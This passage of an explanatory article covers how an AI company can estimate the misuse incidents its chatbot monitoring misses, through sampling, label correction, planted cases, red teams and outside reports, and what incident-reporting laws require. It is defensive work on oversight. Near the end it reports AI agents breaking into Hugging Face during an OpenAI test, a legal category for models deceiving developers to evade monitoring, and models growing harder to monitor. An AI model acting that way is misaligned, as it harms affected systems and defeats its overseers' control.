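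The computer scientist Gerard Salton criticized the study. According to Eurospider's *How transparent and verifiable is artificial intelligence*, much of the debate was about searches that return a fixed set of matches rather than a ranked list. A classifier's scores produce a ranked list, so an AI company at least knows where to look first for what it missed.

### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

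The most direct method is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. At step 3, these contain 15 incidents, or about one in 66,000. The number of reviews n that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident solves

(1 − 15 / 994,340)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives about 199,000. If the whole sample comes from a single day, about 180,000 are enough, because reviewers then work through a noticeable share of that day's conversations without reading any of them twice. At $2 each, 199,000 reviews cost about $400,000, or 35 times what the service spends on reviewing a day's alerts.

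Even then, one incident gives only a very imprecise estimate. For a margin of error of about 40% in either direction, reviewers would have to find around 25 incidents, which would take roughly 1.7 million reviews.

If reviewers find no incidents in n random reviews, the "rule of three" lets the company be 95% sure that the true rate is below about 3 / n. Suppose the company reads 10,000 random unflagged conversations and they are all harmless. It can then rule out more than about 300 missed incidents a day. That means recall is at least 22%, so the clean result is only weak evidence that the pipeline catches most incidents.

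Using the scores greatly reduces the number of reviews needed to find a missed incident. The 50,000 conversations just below the threshold, which the service would flag at step 4, contain 10 of the 15 missed incidents, or one in 5,000. Reviewing about 15,000 of these conversations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed incident (13,000 if they all come from one day).

### From a sample to an estimate

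Suppose reviewers read 500 conversations from this band every day for 30 days and find three incidents. They have read 15,000 of 1.5 million conversations, or one in 100, so the estimate is 300 missed incidents in the month, or 10 a day. The pipeline catches 85 each day, so its estimated recall is 85 / 95, or 89%. Because the estimate is based on only three incidents, the true figure for the band could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 29 a day, which puts recall between about 75% and 98%.

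The estimate also leaves out the 944,340 conversations with the lowest scores, which contain the other five incidents. So 89% is a maximum, like Blair and Maron's figures, and the true recall is 85%. Reading 100 of the lowest-scoring conversations a day wouldn't help much, since reviewers would find an incident about once every five years.

To estimate incidents across all conversations, a company can give each conversation a known chance of being selected for review, higher for suspicious ones but never zero. It then counts each incident it finds as 1 divided by that chance. An incident in a conversation with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100, and one in a conversation with a 0.01% chance counts as 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, even if the suspicion scores are poor.

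*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of being selected. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples drawn by views alone. A chatbot company could use the same method without weighting by views.

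In a simulation, the researchers made the risk score much worse at telling violations from other posts. The estimates stayed right on average, but the margin of error grew by 63%. The researchers also tried relying more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power. This made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, probably because any low-scoring violation that turned up then counted for an enormous number of others.

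### Correcting for wrong labels

Pinterest has an AI model label its samples, which costs about 95% less than human review. At one cent per review, the hypothetical service's AI reviewer could read 199,000 conversations for about $2,000. But when harm is this rare, the AI reviewer's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

The standard correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for AI models that judge text:

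true share = (measured share − F) / (R − F)

Here R and F are the labeler's recall and false-positive rate. Suppose an AI reviewer with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate labels a random sample of all the service's traffic. It will mark about 1.0094% of conversations as harmful, about a hundred times the true share. The formula gives (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, the correct base rate.

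That only works if the company knows F almost perfectly. It would calculate about twice the true base rate if it believed F was 0.99%, and a negative base rate if it believed F was 1.01%. Measuring F to within 0.01 percentage points would take nearly four million harmless conversations with reliable labels.

The estimate is negative whenever the measured share is below the false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, which raises the average estimate. In simulations of Covid antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the method overestimated prevalence, largely because of this replacement, when at most 5% of people had antibodies and the test wrongly flagged at least 5% of those without them.

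Dobi and colleagues worry more about their labeler's false positives than about the violations it misses, because even a few false positives can greatly inflate the measured prevalence of a rare violation. They therefore treat a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

For harm as rare as the invented service's, it seems better to have people check everything the AI reviewer marks as harmful. A sample of 199,000 unflagged conversations would then need about 2,000 human reviews, and the total cost would be around $6,000 instead of $400,000. These checks remove the false positives, so the company only has to divide the number of confirmed incidents by the AI reviewer's recall. It still needs to know the AI reviewer's recall on well-disguised incidents. If the AI reviewer detects only half of them and the company assumes 95%, the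 estimate will be little more than half the true number.

### Planted cases and red teams

A company can also stage incidents and see whether the pipeline catches them. Rao and colleagues write that validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage, so a company will probably need to combine several imperfect methods.

Planted cases can keep reviewers alert and also measure recall. If the invented service slips 100 harmful conversations into its traffic and catches 85, its recall on such cases is between about 77% and 91%. That range is narrower than the one from 15,000 reviews of real traffic, and getting it takes a tiny fraction of the work. The method tests the whole pipeline, including the human reviewers at the end. The company has to keep a secret list of the planted cases so that it can remove them from its statistics and make sure nobody reports them to the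 police.

Planted cases can overstate recall because people write them about the kinds of harm they already know. Suppose the pipeline catches 95% of familiar misuse and 30% of new kinds, and real incidents are split evenly between the two. Recall is then 62.5%, but the company will measure 95% if all the planted cases are familiar ones. Engineers can also tune a classifier to recognize planted cases, so the people who write the cases should work separately from the engineers and keep writing new ones.

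In a red-team exercise, skilled people try to get past the safeguards, as Anthropic's paid testers did with its classifiers. These exercises are good at finding blind spots nobody had thought of, but the testers' success rate can't be converted into recall. If testers succeed in 10 of 200 attempts, the pipeline does not necessarily catch 95% of real incidents, because most real offenders are less skilled and a few may be more persistent. The success rate also depends on how long the testers keep trying, so it is best used to compare two versions of a pipeline under the same conditions.

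### Comparing with outside reports

Victims, police forces, journalists and other companies sometimes discover incidents on their own. Suppose the invented service's pipeline catches 2,550 incidents in a month. Outsiders report 40, and the pipeline had already caught 34 of them. That suggests a recall of 34 / 40, or 85%, and a total of 2,550 / 0.85 = 3,000 incidents.

Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 85% of the fish in a later catch are marked, the first catch probably contained about 85% of all the fish. With only 40 reports, the plausible range for the pipeline's recall is about 71% to 93%.

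The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to report incidents the pipeline caught and incidents it missed, but they may be more likely to report either kind. For example, they may notice mainly the blatant cases, which are also the easiest for the pipeline to catch. If the pipeline catches 95% of blatant cases and 75% of subtle ones, reports that cover only blatant cases will make its overall recall look like 95%.

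On the other hand, if the pipeline blocks a harmful answer in time, there may be no victim to complain. All the reports would then concern incidents that the pipeline missed, and the formula would give a recall of zero even if the pipeline were excellent. So the method works best for harms that the pipeline detects but doesn't prevent. The company also has to match each report to a conversation. If it can't find the conversation behind a scam letter, it may wrongly count the scam as a miss.

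Outside reports are useful even when there are too few for a calculation, because the company can trace each incident through its logs and see where the process failed. The classifier may have given it a low score, or a reviewer may have dismissed it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the pipeline flagged the first account and management decided against a referral, a decision that would not show up in any recall figure for the classifier.

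*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't help here because there were no alerts to scale up.

The AI model that judged the conversations had often noticed the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described mishandled order confirmations or shopping carts, but the judge's scoring form had no category for such defects, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Connecting the judge's notes to the gate might have caught many of the defects, but making the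 judge more sensitive would have changed nothing.

### Classifiers that inherit blind spots

Companies train a new classifier partly on reviewers' decisions about the old one's alerts, so those labels cover only what the old classifier flagged. Suppose offenders discover a wording that scores just below the invented service's threshold and use it in ten conversations a day, none of which a reviewer sees. After a month, the unflagged traffic contains 300 of these harmful conversations. When engineers build the next training set, they take their examples of ordinary conversations from this traffic, and any of the 300 they include are labeled "harmless".

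The new classifier learns to score this wording even lower. If the engineers test it on data with the same kind of labels, the test will count each of these misses as a correct decision. They won't notice the problem, and measured recall could rise while real recall falls.

Random checks break this cycle. If reviewers read 500 randomly chosen conversations a day from the band below the threshold, the company has a 95% chance of seeing the new wording within 30 days. This costs $1,000 a day, about 9% on top of the $11,320 it spends reviewing alerts. If the company can't hire more reviewers, it should make time by dropping the 500 least suspicious alerts from the normal queue. Those alerts contain at most two or three incidents a day, while ten a day get through for as long as the new wording goes undetected.

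Part of the budget should also go to the lowest-scoring conversations. An AI reviewer that works differently from the classifier could read 20,000 of them a day, with people checking what it flags. This would cost about $600 a day and find an incident roughly every ten days.

The company should also record why each case was chosen for review, because it can use only randomly selected cases to estimate how common a harm is. Pinterest keeps measurement separate from enforcement for similar reasons. It uses risk scores from its enforcement models to help decide which posts to sample, but never as labels.

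### When a measure starts to mislead

If the invented service raises its threshold from step 3 to step 2, precision rises from 1.5% to 9.1% and the cost per incident caught falls from $133 to $22. A manager could present both changes as improvements, even though the service now misses 40 incidents a day instead of 15.

A change in severity is even easier to overlook. Suppose reviewers catch 60 spam runs and 25 malware cases a day, at a daily cost of $11,320. The next year, for the same cost, they catch 100 spam runs and 10 malware cases a day. Daily catches rise from 85 to 110, and the cost per catch falls from $133 to $103. But if stopping a spam run averts $50 of harm and stopping a malware case averts $5,000, the harm averted falls from $128,000 to $55,000 a day.

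The table lists these and some other signs that people may be improving a number instead of the pipeline.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision rises while catches fall | A higher threshold | The estimated number of missed incidents |
| Incidents get cheaper and milder | Reviewers or engineers favor easy cases | Harm averted per dollar |
| Reviewers close more cases and uphold fewer | They dismiss alerts without reading them | Planted cases |
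| Recall on planted cases rises, and so do outside reports of missed incidents | Engineers have tuned the classifier to the planted cases | New cases written by someone else |
| Alerts drop right after an update | The new version no longer recognizes some harm | The new version's scores for old incidents |

Precision can rise because the classifier has improved, and catches can fall because there is less harm to catch. To tell whether these innocent explanations apply, someone has to estimate how many incidents the pipeline missed.

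It is harder to mislead people with several figures published together. For the invented service at step 3, a useful set would be:

- **Incidents:** an estimated 95 a day, with a range of 87 to 114, not counting any among the lowest-scoring conversations.
- **Catches and recall:** 85 incidents a day, broken down by severity, for a recall of at most 89%, with a range of 75% to 98%.
- **False alarms:** 5,575 harmless conversations a day that people read because of an alert, and the number of harmless users who lost an account or had a reply blocked.
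- **Delay:** the typical time between an incident and the company's response.
- **Cost:** total spending, and the cost of the last incidents caught as well as the average.

Reporting these figures together would show that raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Where there is enough data, the company should also report recall by language and by group, because an overall figure can hide gaps like the one in OpenAI's image classifier.

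### What the law requires companies to track

Legal duties cover much less than this. They concern individual serious incidents, mostly at the developers of the largest models. As of July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

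The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025).

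A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In effect, they must look for what their own monitoring missed. A company's report has to include the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, so the company needs logs to trace an incident back to its cause. Companies must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

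Providers of AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for these systems to December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter.

In California, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

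- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

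Only the last of these can apply before anyone gets hurt. A company that never checks whether its models evade monitoring is unlikely to discover such a case.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It allows 72 hours from identifying an incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

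Because these deadlines start at discovery, a company with poor recall has fewer incidents to report. California's law limits this incentive somewhat by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and follow what they published, and by letting members of the public report incidents. But the law doesn't require companies to estimate how many incidents they missed, and ordinary fraud or spam is far less severe than the incidents it covers.

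An incident in July 2026 tested these rules. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* presents the case as evidence that information-sharing requirements need to be better. OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

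The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. A company can report the number it knows about, but estimating the true number also requires knowing its recall, the share of incidents it catches. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, companies may catch a smaller share of incidents and have fewer to report, even if the models behave no better.
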